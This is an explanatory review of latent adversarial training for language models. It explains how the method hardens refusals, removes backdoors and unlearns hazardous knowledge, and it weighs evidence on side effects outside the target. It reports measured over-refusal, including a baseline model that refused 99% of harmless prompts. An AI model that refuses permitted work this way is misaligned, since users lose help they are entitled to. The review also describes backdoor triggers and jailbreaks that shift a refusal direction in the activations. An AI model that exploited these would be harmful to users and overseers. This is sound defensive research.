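# How latent adversarial training changes a language model's representations outside the behaviour it targets

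## Latent adversarial training and what counts as change outside its target

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a neural network to keep giving the desired output while a search procedure disturbs its internal activations. Researchers first tried it mainly on image classifiers. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, extended it to language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, then used it to strengthen a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, remove backdoors (bad responses that a hidden trigger phrase sets off) and suppress unwanted knowledge, such as knowledge useful for biological or cyber attacks.

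Each of these aims is narrow, but the training adjusts weights that the model uses for every text, so it may also change how the model represents arithmetic, French or the plot of a novel. Finding out how much it does so requires knowing what happens in a training step and deciding what counts as a change outside the target.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A lookup table first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B, a model common in this research) then updates the vector at each position. These intermediate numbers are called activations.

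In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on each position separately. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the update for the token at position t in layer l as

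```
h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l)
```

where h is the vector at that position, a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds. The vector is therefore a running total. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and researchers call it the residual stream. One consequence matters for everything below: a change to the stream at layer 8 is part of the input to layer 9 and to all the layers after that, unless a later layer happens to cancel it.

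A representation, in what follows, is the pattern of activations that a model produces for a given input at a given layer.

### The objective

Now cut the model at one layer. Call everything before the cut f, which turns text into activations, and everything after it g, which turns activations into output probabilities. The whole model is then g(f(x)). Casper and colleagues state the objective of LAT as

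```
min over θ   Σ_i   max over δ_i   L( g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i )      with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε
```

The i-th training example has an input x_i and a desired output y_i. The perturbation δ_i is a set of numbers added to the activations f(x_i). L is the loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired output, so the loss is high when the model is unlikely to produce that output. The inner maximization finds the perturbation that raises the loss most. The double bars denote the perturbation's length, which ε limits. In the language-model work, this length is usually the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The outer minimization then adjusts θ, the weights of both f and g, to lower the loss with the perturbation in place.

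Researchers call the inner search "the adversary". It exists only during training, and nobody expects a real attacker to alter the activations directly, as Casper and colleagues state explicitly. They suggest that some failures that are hard to find by searching through possible texts may be much easier to find by searching through possible activations. They also note that some internal states correspond to no real input. LAT can therefore train a model on states that no text would produce. To limit this, they clip the perturbed activations to the range of values in the unperturbed batch.

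### Targeted and untargeted perturbations

The objective above is untargeted LAT, in which the adversary steers the model away from the desired output but not toward any particular alternative. If the desired output is a refusal, the adversary succeeds whether the model complies or produces gibberish.

In targeted LAT the adversary pushes towards one specific bad output. Sheshadri and colleagues pair each harmful request with a harmless completion (a refusal) and a harmful one (compliance), and use two mirrored losses:

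```
adversary:  −log P(harmful)  − log(1 − P(harmless))
weights:    −log P(harmless) − log(1 − P(harmful))
```

Both lines use the model's probabilities with the perturbation added. To take an invented example, suppose a single token decides between refusing and complying, and a well-trained chat model gives refusal a probability of 0.95 and compliance 0.01 without a perturbation. The loss for the weights is then about 0.06, and ordinary fine-tuning has almost nothing left to correct. If the adversary finds a perturbation that moves the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.6, the loss rises to about 2.5, which gives training a strong signal from a request the model already handled correctly without the perturbation.

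The undesired output in targeted LAT can be something other than a harmful instruction. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies targeted LAT to statements from a personality inventory, with an adversary that pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements.

### One training step

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) reimplemented targeted LAT as a baseline for their own defence and reported the settings they used.

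In each training step, the model processes a batch of harmful prompts while the procedure adds a perturbation, δ, to the residual stream at four places: the embedding (the vectors that come out of the lookup table) and layers 8, 16 and 24. The procedure then improves δ by projected gradient descent. Each iteration computes how the adversary's loss would respond to a small change in each number of δ, moves δ a little in the most damaging direction, and pulls it back within the bound if its L2 norm exceeds 6.0. Assogba and colleagues repeat this 16 times before changing the weights. They then keep the perturbation in place and make four updates that raise the probability of the refusal. The updates go to low-rank adapters on the attention and MLP parts of the model, which are small added matrices that take less computation to train than the full weights. The whole run lasts 500 steps, after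 which the procedure discards the perturbations and keeps the altered weights.

He and colleagues estimate that the inner search takes about two thirds of the computation in LAT, even with only eight rounds.

Sheshadri and colleagues apply the perturbation only at prompt positions, because the adversary and the weights are optimised on different completions of the prompt. The perturbation still affects the completion, since attention carries information forward from the prompt.

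Researchers have chosen which layers to perturb by trial and error. Casper and colleagues perturbed a single early layer, the fourth of 32, in Llama-2-7B-chat. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers at once, each with its own bound. They settled on four layers spread evenly through the network, using layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 for refusal and 4, 12, 20 and 28 for backdoors. They chose the size of the bound by sweeping over values. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to interpret the size of a perturbation or to choose one on principle. This makes LAT models hard to compare, since two models with the same nominal bound may have faced adversaries of quite different strength.

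The layers the adversary perturbs may differ from the layers whose weights change. For example, a perturbation at layer 16 can lead to weight updates in both earlier and later layers.

### Three ways to hold the rest of the model in place

Training only on harmful prompts and refusals could produce a model that refuses everything. Practical versions of LAT therefore add a retention term to the loss to keep the model's old behaviour on harmless data. Training computes this term without the adversary.

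The simplest version is interleaved fine-tuning, which alternates the adversarial batches with batches of harmless conversations. The loss on the harmless batches is the negative log probability of a good answer from the dataset. Sheshadri and colleagues did this for Llama-2 with UltraChat, a large collection of instructional conversations. This keeps the model competent at such conversations, but it also trains the model to give the dataset's answers, which may differ from what the original model would have written.

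A KL penalty uses the original model itself as the standard. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution Q lies from another, P:

```
KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v  P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )
```

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v, where P is the original model's probability distribution and Q is the trained model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the original model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two tokens and the trained model assigns them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02. Sheshadri and colleagues used this penalty for Llama-3 and found that it generally worked better than interleaving. They suggest that it helps most when the harmless dataset is of poor quality relative to the model.

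Both of these terms look only at the output. Activation matching instead compares the internal vectors. It comes from work on unlearning, the removal of a body of knowledge from a trained model, and in particular from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who also built a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Their method in its best-known form is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write its loss as

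```
α_f · E‖ z_forget − c·u ‖²   +   α_r · E‖ z_retain − z_retain(original) ‖²
```

Here z stands for the activations at one chosen layer and E for an average over texts. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards c·u, where u is a random direction and c a fixed scale, so the model's representation of that text becomes unrelated to its content. The second term penalises any departure from the original model's activations on harmless text. The two α's weight the terms, and for the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the second term 1,200 times the weight of the first.

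RMU trains weights only at the chosen layer and the two before it. All later layers stay frozen, so a perfect match at the chosen layer would also leave the output on the retained text unchanged. This guarantee covers only the texts in the retain set, for which Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. They had also assembled harmless biology and computing texts, but found that unlearning worked better when the retained text clearly differed in content from the hazardous text.

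RMU is not a form of LAT, but Sheshadri and colleagues combined the two by adding an adversary to only the first term of RMU's loss. The adversary's perturbation makes the model better at predicting the hazardous text, and training adjusts the weights to scramble the representation despite that perturbation.

### What counts as collateral change

Collateral change means a difference between the original model and the trained model in how they represent inputs or concepts outside the target behaviour. The original model is the model just before LAT. In the refusal experiments, this was a chat model that had already been through safety training.

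This is a claim about the model's internals, and it does not imply that the model has become worse. If training rotated all the activations at layer 16 and adjusted the later layers to match, nearly every activation value at that layer would change, but the output would stay the same. Capability loss, by contrast, means that the model does worse at some task. Inferring internal change from capability loss is safer than the reverse, because a model that now gets a sum wrong must be computing something differently. But the internal difference may be slight if the model was already close to getting the sum wrong.

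Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is another kind of change. A model that declines to explain how to kill a process on a computer may represent operating systems exactly as it did before and only have classed the request as dangerous. Its score on a test of computing knowledge could then fall even though it has lost no knowledge. To check for over-refusal, Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones and counted how many the trained models still answered.

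Other changes are the purpose of the training, as when RMU replaces the representation of a passage on pathogens with a random vector. One can usually tell from the input whether a change is intended, but the personality experiment is an exception. It trains on statements about character to make the model safer, so a change in how the model represents a harmful request would be intended even though the training data contained no such requests.

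It helps to sort inputs by their distance from the target:

| Target behaviour | Target inputs | Near inputs | Far inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak | Harmless requests worded like harmful ones | Arithmetic, translation, grammar |
| Backdoor | Prompts that contain the trigger | Similar prompts without it | The same |
| Hazardous knowledge | Questions on weaponising a pathogen | Introductory virology; a harmless question that contains a term from the hazardous texts | The same |

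One should expect trouble first in the near column. Li and colleagues tested a version of their method that steers towards a "novice" direction instead of a random one, and found that the model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. The resemblance to the target can also be superficial. According to Dang and colleagues, a single term from the hazardous texts can disrupt an unlearned model's answer to an otherwise unrelated question.

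Some change in the representations of near inputs is probably unavoidable, and perhaps even desirable. A defence against unseen jailbreaks has to generalise beyond its training prompts, which is likely to affect harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. Far inputs make a cleaner test, because there is no reason for their representations to change, however the target is defined. But the result still depends on the retention data. A model trained on thousands of harmless conversations has had direct practice in keeping its conversational behaviour, and much less in keeping other abilities, such as long division. A fair test would include far inputs that the retention data do not cover.

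### Why a matched control is needed

If a LAT model represents arithmetic problems differently from the original model, the adversary may not be the cause. The LAT model has also had several hundred updates on refusals, and perhaps many more on UltraChat, and ordinary fine-tuning of that kind changes activations too.

To isolate the adversary's effect, researchers can train a matched control by fine-tuning the original model with the same data, losses, retention term and number of updates, but without the latent adversary. The difference between the control and the original shows the effect of fine-tuning alone, and the difference between the LAT model and the control shows what the adversary adds. The sizes of these two differences need not sum to the size of the total difference between the LAT model and the original, since they may point in different directions. Training several controls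 with different random seeds would also be wise, because even runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models.

Sheshadri and colleagues already trained most of the models needed to compare training with and without LAT. For backdoors, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, both with and without LAT. They did the same with RMU. In the refusal experiments, the LAT models also trained against perturbations of the embeddings. For Llama-2, a comparison model trained with the embedding perturbations alone isolates the contribution of the deeper layers. For Llama-3, the reported comparison is with plain refusal training, so any difference mixes the effects of the embedding and deeper-layer perturbations. In all these cases, they compared the models by their behaviour and left the analysis of internal mechanisms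 to future work.

Casper and colleagues also compare against a model trained under random latent perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones. This separates the effect of perturbations aimed at causing failure from that of noise in general. If random perturbations shifted representations far from the target as much as adversarial ones did, the cause would be training on perturbed activations of any sort. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) applies the same logic outside LAT, comparing the hidden states of noise-trained models, layer by layer, with those of models fine-tuned on clean data.

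## What changes in capability and behaviour outside the target

If LAT disturbs how a model represents arithmetic or French, the model should sometimes get arithmetic or French wrong. Researchers have looked for such side effects mainly with standard benchmarks, and the losses they attribute to the latent adversary are usually under three percentage points. To explain these losses, we need to know how large they are, how much of them the adversary causes, and whether the model has lost an ability or only become less willing to answer.

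Nearly every study uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives a score of about 0.25. AGIEval is a similar test built from human examinations. In MT-Bench, the model writes free-form answers, which a stronger language model grades.

### Refusal training

Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 0.638 on MMLU. It scored 0.639 after plain refusal training and 0.613 (standard error 0.009 over three random seeds) after refusal training with adversaries at the embeddings and at four deeper layers. MT-Bench scores were similar, at 0.836 with plain refusal training and 0.829 with the adversaries. The model trained with adversaries still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests.

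The fall of 0.026 on MMLU is probably real, but three runs are not enough to establish it, because the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors (0.039) on either side of the mean, which is more than the fall. The fall also combines the effects of the latent and embedding adversaries.

The Llama-2 experiment separates the effect of the latent adversary from that of embedding perturbations. With embedding perturbations only, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.448 on MMLU and 0.622 on MT-Bench and answered 94.4% of the harmless requests, compared with 0.464, 0.633 and 97.6% for the original model. When Sheshadri and colleagues added the latent adversary, MMLU rose slightly and the share of harmless requests answered rose to 96.2%, but MT-Bench fell to 0.586. The latent adversary therefore seems to have made this model's free-form answers somewhat worse without hurting its multiple-choice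 performance. The standard errors on the two MT-Bench scores are small (0.002 and 0.007), but that may be partly luck, since the score for plain refusal training had a standard error of 0.045.

Llama-3 lost more on MMLU, which is a little surprising because it was trained with the KL penalty, generally the more effective retention term. A more capable model may have more capability to lose, but one model of each kind is too few to tell.

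In Llama-3, untargeted LAT harmed general performance less than targeted LAT did, but more than plain refusal training did. It also gave much weaker protection against two of the attacks, so it may have done less harm simply because it was a weaker intervention.

### Backdoors and unlearning

The backdoor experiments come closer to using a matched control. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models, each with a different trigger phrase, using DPO for 1,024 steps, with and without a latent adversary. All five originally scored 0.464 on MMLU. They scored 0.465 or 0.466 after DPO alone and between 0.457 and 0.460 after DPO with LAT. Every model scored lower with LAT than with DPO alone, but only by 0.005 to 0.008.

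In another version, the training prompts included approximate reconstructions of the triggers. Four models then lost between 0.007 and 0.010 relative to DPO, and the fifth lost 0.023. Each figure comes from one trained model, so the larger loss could be due to that backdoor or to an unlucky run.

A separate test used prompts without the trigger, which are close to the targeted inputs, and scored the replies with a reward model trained to tell safe from unsafe responses. For one backdoor, the average reward was 2.640 in the original model, 3.557 after DPO and 3.077 after DPO with LAT, so the LAT model scored higher than the original but lower than its control, DPO alone. For another backdoor, the LAT model scored slightly above its control (3.947 against 3.895). Sheshadri and colleagues found no substantial evidence of harm overall.

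Another experiment used LAT in removing knowledge about Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B-chat. The existing removal method trains the model on a version of the books in which generic content replaces the distinctive content. The variant used in this experiment also lowers the probability of the original text. The original model scored 0.467 on MMLU. The model trained with the variant scored 0.456 without LAT (standard error 0.003) and 0.439 with it (standard error 0.006), so LAT accounts for 0.017 of the total drop of 0.028.

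The result reversed in a second version, where the LAT model scored 0.440 and its control 0.432. This version trained low-rank adapters and let the adversary make larger changes along directions in which the activations naturally vary more. The paper describes it as having less of a tradeoff with general capabilities, but the result reversed because the control's score fell, while the LAT model's score stayed almost the same.

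The table collects the main comparisons from Sheshadri and colleagues. The last column gives the LAT model's score minus that of its control.

| Use | Test | Original | Control | With LAT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama-3 (control has no embedding adversary) | MMLU | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 | −0.026 |
| Refusal, Llama-2 | MT-Bench | 0.633 | 0.622 | 0.586 | −0.036 |
| Five backdoors, triggers unknown | MMLU | 0.464 | 0.465 to 0.466 | 0.457 to 0.460 | −0.005 to −0.008 |
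| Harry Potter | MMLU | 0.467 | 0.456 | 0.439 | −0.017 |
| Harry Potter, adapters and reshaped bound | MMLU | 0.467 | 0.432 | 0.440 | +0.008 |
| Hazardous knowledge, RMU | AGIEval | 0.395 | 0.358 | 0.337 | −0.021 |
| Hazardous knowledge, gradient ascent | AGIEval | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.321 | +0.019 |

### How much of an unlearning loss belongs to LAT

The RMU figures show how misleading a comparison with the original model alone can be. Zephyr-7B lost 0.058 on AGIEval between its original state and RMU with LAT, and this loss splits into two parts:

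```
original − RMU               0.395 − 0.358 = 0.037
RMU − RMU with LAT           0.358 − 0.337 = 0.021
original − RMU with LAT      0.395 − 0.337 = 0.058
```

The latent adversary accounted for 36% of the loss, and RMU for the rest. Adding LAT to RMU lowered the MMLU score by a further 0.012.

Even the extra AGIEval loss of 0.021 may overstate the adversary's effect on unrelated abilities, because the LAT model also unlearned more. It scored 0.244 on hazardous cybersecurity questions, about the level of guessing, compared with 0.284 without LAT. Unlearning this thoroughly by any method could cause some of the extra damage on AGIEval. One could test this by increasing the strength of RMU without LAT until it unlearned as much, then comparing the AGIEval scores.

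The results differ for gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign low probability to the hazardous text while also training it normally on harmless text. Without LAT, this method lowered Zephyr's AGIEval score from 0.395 to 0.302. With LAT, the mean score was 0.321, even though the model answered fewer of the hazardous biology questions correctly (0.269, against 0.374 without LAT). The standard error on the 0.321 is 0.06, about three times the apparent gain in retention, so the AGIEval result is compatible with LAT having helped, harmed or done nothing.

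For a model that has unlearned hazardous biology and cyber knowledge, MMLU's questions on virology and computer security are close to the target, but those on history and law are not. A one-point drop in the average score might therefore come entirely from a few subjects near the target.

### Noise in the scores

In the hazardous-knowledge experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues evaluated the models on 1,000 samples. A score p measured on n independent questions has a standard error of about

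```
√( p(1 − p) / n )
```

For p = 0.35 and n = 1,000, the standard error from the choice of questions is 0.015, not much smaller than the 0.021 attributed to LAT. The reported standard errors are smaller (0.002 for RMU and 0.006 for RMU with LAT) because they measure variation between training runs. If all the runs answer the same questions, averaging over seeds does not remove the error from the choice of questions.

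On the other hand, the formula overstates the uncertainty when two models answer the same questions, since most questions will be easy or hard for both. The uncertainty in the difference depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In an invented example with 1,000 questions, suppose LAT turned 50 right answers wrong and 29 wrong answers right. The net loss is 21 questions, with a standard error of about 9, which would be fairly good evidence of a real loss. If instead 120 answers got worse and 99 got better, the net loss would still be 21, but the standard error would be about 15.

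A benchmark average can hide many answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A drop in the average that came from many changes in both directions would be weaker evidence that the model had become less capable, and stronger evidence that it had changed, than the same drop from a few answers becoming wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues report the averages but not how many answers changed in each direction. Publishing the answers to each question would easily settle which happened.

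### Adversarial and random perturbations

Casper and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random ones of equal size, which can show whether the cost comes from the adversary or from noise in general. They planted backdoors in a model, then fine-tuned it on clean data under latent adversarial, input-level adversarial or random latent perturbations. For text, they applied the input-level perturbations to the embeddings. They repeated the experiment with several perturbation sizes and plotted each checkpoint's performance on clean data against its robustness.

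In image classification, every checkpoint with the best available combination of clean accuracy and robustness came from LAT, so random noise never gave a better trade-off. The result was weaker for a text classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured. LAT did best where accuracy and robustness were most evenly balanced, but other methods sometimes did better elsewhere.

For Llama-2-7B-chat, clean performance meant the loss on held-out desirable replies. On one dataset, the losses on good and bad replies moved together, so all the methods lay roughly on a single line. On the other dataset, LAT gave a better trade-off than embedding perturbations. These results give no evidence that adversarial perturbations harm clean performance more than random ones do for the same gain in robustness.

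This probably does not carry over very far to unrelated abilities. The held-out replies came from the same kind of data as the training examples, so they do not test inputs unlike the training data. Casper and colleagues also chose which layer to perturb by looking for high clean and robust performance, so their results show LAT at its best. They describe LAT as less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training.

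In some configurations, fine-tuning Llama-2 on clean data strengthened its planted backdoors, a change the training did not target, even though the data contained no triggers. This happened with latent adversarial, embedding and random perturbations, so the effect does not require an adversary.

### LAT for protecting private data

More recent evidence comes from applying LAT to privacy rather than to refusal or hazardous knowledge. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) uses it to stop a model from revealing private details in a document while answering questions about that document. The adversary perturbs a hidden layer to bring out the private details, and a KL penalty serves as the retention term.

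Duddu and He tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in three applications. Combined accuracy on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, fell in all nine cases, by between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points. These figures measure the combined effect of LAT and a separate filter that checks and rewrites the output, so they do not isolate LAT. The test also used only 100 questions from each benchmark, and the largest fall, from 62.5% to 57.2% for Ministral-8B, has a standard deviation of 9.5 points across five runs. The training included other questions from the same two benchmarks to protect these abilities, so abilities without such practice may have suffered more.

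Duddu and He also measured LAT without the filter on the applications themselves. When Ministral-8B answered questions about a document, its F1 score (the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, from 0 to 1) fell from 0.637 to 0.563 with LAT, then recovered to 0.624 once the filter had rewritten the flagged answers. They explain that the rewriting removes unnecessary or malformed text. If so, much of the apparent loss came from how the model expressed answers it could still find. But this explanation fails for gemma-2-9b on a task that asks which categories several private sets have in common. Its score dropped from 0.778 to 0.629, and the filter raised it only to 0.638.

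LAT sharply reduced leaks under the adversarial prompts, as intended, but it also increased some leaks under indirect requests. When Duddu and He asked gemma-2-9b indirectly for private details, for instance by having it describe them or spell them out, the share of outputs that leaked something word for word rose from 0.61 to 0.89 in one application.

### Unwillingness and lost ability

Benchmarks can count a refusal as a wrong answer, and some scoring methods hide refusals altogether. The usual software for MMLU compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answer options, so a model that would have refused in a written reply still gets the point if it ranks the correct option highest. Sheshadri and colleagues used software that normally works this way, so their MMLU losses probably reflect changed rankings among the options rather than refusals.

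In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) trained models against perturbations of the embeddings alone, a precursor of the deeper perturbations in LAT. They pointed out a related problem in earlier evaluations, which had used the chat template (the formatting that marks text as a user's message) when testing safety but not when testing capability, even though real users cannot switch between the two.

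Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", in the same grammatical style as the harmful requests in a standard safety test, and submitted them with the template. A model trained with R2D2, an older method that uses adversarial text instead of perturbed embeddings, often refused them, apparently because it had learned to react to the grammar of the harmful requests as well as their content. The models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained refused far fewer. However, they ran MMLU without the template, as is usual, so their MMLU scores also don't measure how the models behave with it.

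Some evidence suggests that willingness and ability can change separately inside a model. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) used the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction in the residual stream that predicts whether a request is harmful. Successful jailbreaks moved the activations along this direction, towards the harmless end. When the researchers reset the activations along it to their usual value for harmful prompts, the attacks largely stopped working, and the researchers observed no decline in the quality of the generated text. A model could therefore start refusing many more requests after a fairly specific internal change.

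The separation is not perfect, however. In early small-scale experiments, setting the component along this direction to zero significantly degraded performance, possibly because the model does not normally encounter such activations. Yu and colleagues therefore set the component to its average value for harmless prompts instead.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* measured over-refusal in Qwen3-8B, with standard targeted LAT as a baseline. The test used 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic, on subjects such as medicine, computer security and fiction. The original model refused 53% of them, and after LAT it refused 99%.

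The researchers had chosen a checkpoint from before the model's benchmark scores began to fall. Its scores on MMLU, school mathematics problems and a test of truthfulness therefore did not reveal that it had stopped answering nearly every question of a certain kind. They attribute this to the benchmarks' plainly innocuous questions, which even a very cautious model will answer.

By contrast, the LAT version of Llama-3 answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The two evaluations used different models, and their tests differed greatly in difficulty. The original Llama-3 answered every harmless request in its test, which suggests that the requests were too easy to reveal much. Sheshadri and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can miss replies that politely redirect the user. The Qwen evaluation used a language model as judge and counted such replies as refusals.

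The 99% figure also needs some caution, since it comes from one model and from researchers who used LAT as a baseline for their own method. But the judge's errors are unlikely to explain a 46-point gap from the original model. This gap may well be the largest documented change outside the target, and it is a change in behaviour rather than capability.

### Training on personality statements

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* reports the clearest case of LAT changing behaviour far from its training data. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with 66 statements describing undesirable traits, such as "I insult people", from a public collection of personality questionnaires. The adversary acted on the embeddings and four deeper layers. The training data contained no harmful requests, and the loss had no retention term. After 30 steps, the model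 complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test, whether they were posed directly or through five kinds of jailbreak.

Ordinary targeted LAT used 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 harmless ones, and took about 100 steps to reduce compliance with direct requests to roughly 5%. So a very small amount of training on one subject had a large effect on another.

The researchers considered two explanations for the effect other than the personality statements. The first was a sentence in the training prompt that allowed the model to decline to answer and supplied the wording of a refusal. When they removed that sentence and retrained the model, it still complied with only 4% of direct harmful requests. The second was that the model had become reluctant to answer anything. It refused 66% of the 1,000 toxic-looking but harmless prompts, which is 13 points more than the original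 model and far below the 99% for ordinary LAT. This increase in over-refusal is too small to account for the change.

Other versions of the training data also eventually reduced compliance with harmful requests: random labels, statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests, and inverted labels, which trained the model to endorse the undesirable statements and reject the desirable ones. But they also severely reduced scores on a short version of MMLU, and a model that is losing its general ability to answer questions will give fewer useful answers to harmful ones. When compared at 5% compliance or less, the version with 66 undesirable traits kept at least 19% more of its MMLU performance than any other.

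The content of the statements therefore seems to affect what LAT damages more than whether its effects spread. Even the best version began to lose benchmark performance after step 30. The researchers stopped there for that reason, so the "no loss" result applies to a checkpoint they chose because it had not yet lost performance.

They then applied the same settings to Mistral-7B for eight steps. The success rate of harmful requests fell by 82% on average across six forms of attack. MMLU stayed at 0.61, and scores on science questions and everyday reasoning barely changed. But the score fell from 0.68 to 0.59 on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context, a task very different from answering a personality questionnaire. This drop is larger than any of the MMLU losses above, though the researchers call it modest. It should be treated with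 some caution, because the same set of results gives Mistral a starting score of 0.15 on Winogrande, a two-option test where guessing would give 0.5.

These experiments also lack a matched control, because they used the latent adversary with every version of the training data. The effects of ordinary fine-tuning on the 66 statements might spread in the same way. There is indirect evidence that the adversary contributes. Harmful compliance fell as the perturbation bound increased, with little further reduction beyond a bound of 1, and perturbations at layers 8 to 16 had more effect than those at the embeddings or the final layers. However, this evidence concerns the safety benefit and does not show whether a stronger adversary also causes a larger loss on tasks like Lambada.

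The researchers tentatively explain why disagreement with bad traits harmed other abilities less than agreement with good ones did. Disagreement may suppress a fairly narrow direction in the activations, while agreement may constrain many directions at once and compete with those that other abilities use. They stress that this is an interpretation, not a result, and propose comparing the direction the model learns for disagreement with the one it uses to refuse harmful requests.

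## Why training on one behaviour can move the representations of others

Training Mistral-7B to disagree with 66 statements about bad character also made it worse at predicting the last word of a passage. The most likely explanation is that the model uses the same weights to process both kinds of text, so an update calculated from one also changes how it processes the other. How far the change spreads depends on how similarly the model processes the two texts and on what the retention term preserves. The adversarial perturbations may also have a separate effect.

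### Overlap between inputs

Take a single linear layer, which multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights W to give an activation z = Wx. Suppose we train it on one target input t. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, which points in the direction that would raise the loss fastest. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by

```
ΔW = −η · g tᵀ
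```

and therefore changes the activation of any other input u by

```
Δz(u) = ΔW u = −η · g (t · u)
```

If t and u both have unit length, the activation for t moves by −η·g, and t · u is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. The activation for an unrelated input whose cosine with the target is 0.1 therefore moves one tenth as far as the target's, in the same direction. If an input is at right angles to the target, its activation doesn't move at all.

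Small overlaps can add up over many training examples. Suppose there are 25 mutually perpendicular training inputs, and u has a cosine of 0.1 with each. If training moves the activations for all 25 in the same direction, u moves 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 times as far as any one of them. If it moves them in unrelated directions, u moves about √25 × 0.1 = 0.5 times as far. Refusal training is probably closer to the first case, because every harmful prompt calls for the same kind of output.

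For a whole network, the corresponding formula is

```
Δz(u) ≈ J(u) Δθ = −η · J(u) J(t)ᵀ g
```

Here θ stands for all the trained weights, and the Jacobian J(u) contains the change in each number of u's activation per unit change in each weight. The product J(u) J(t)ᵀ replaces the cosine. It is large when the same weights affect the activations of both inputs in similar ways, and it includes indirect effects, such as a change at layer 5 that reaches layer 16 through the residual stream.

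This first-order account is accurate only for small updates, and the Jacobians change over hundreds of steps. The second half of the formula also assumes plain gradient descent. The optimisers that researchers normally use rescale the step for each weight, so the proportions hold only roughly.

A cosine of 0.1 may be too low an estimate for real language models. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, built a test of unlearning from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities. They chose facts to retain that were more than three links away from the facts to be removed and involved different kinds of relation. Even so, the average cosine between the model's representations of the two groups was 0.55, and only 30.8% of pairs fell below 0.5. Some of this similarity may come from a component that all the model's activations share. Whatever its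 source, a cosine of 0.55 in the one-layer example would make the representation of a retained fact move more than half as far as that of the removed one.

Dahal and colleagues also prove a general result about inputs close to the target. The movements of u and t differ by (J(u) − J(t))Δθ. If the Jacobian changes by at most L times the distance between two representations, then

```
‖Δz(u)‖  ≥  ‖Δz(t)‖ − L · ‖z(u) − z(t)‖ · ‖Δθ‖
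```

So every input within a certain distance of the target has to move when the target moves. Further out, the right-hand side falls below zero and the inequality no longer applies any restriction, so a distant input, such as an arithmetic problem, could move a lot or not at all. Because the result sets only a minimum on movement, it doesn't support Dahal and colleagues' additional claim that it limits how far distant facts can drift.

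### What the retention terms leave free

A retention term can counteract this movement, but each version leaves some of it unopposed.

A KL penalty penalises changes in the output probabilities on the sampled text, but hidden activations can change without affecting those probabilities. Suppose a network has two linear layers, with hidden activation z = Wx and output Vz. If training doubled W and halved V, every hidden activation would double while the output stayed the same for every input, so the penalty would be zero. The penalty would also be zero if the hidden activations moved only in directions that the later layers ignore.

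Training on the harmful prompts moves the activations through the overlap described above, and this freedom only allows them to move. The KL penalty then corrects any part of the movement that affects the output. Training can lower the penalty equally well by moving the activations back or by adjusting later layers to suit the new activations.

Activations at the end of the network have much less room to change without affecting the output. In Llama-2-7B, the last matrix turns 4,096 numbers into scores for 32,000 tokens, and adapters on the attention and MLP parts don't change that matrix. Two final activations that point in different directions will therefore nearly always give different probabilities. If a KL penalty does leave room for hidden change, the main places to look for it are the earlier and middle layers.

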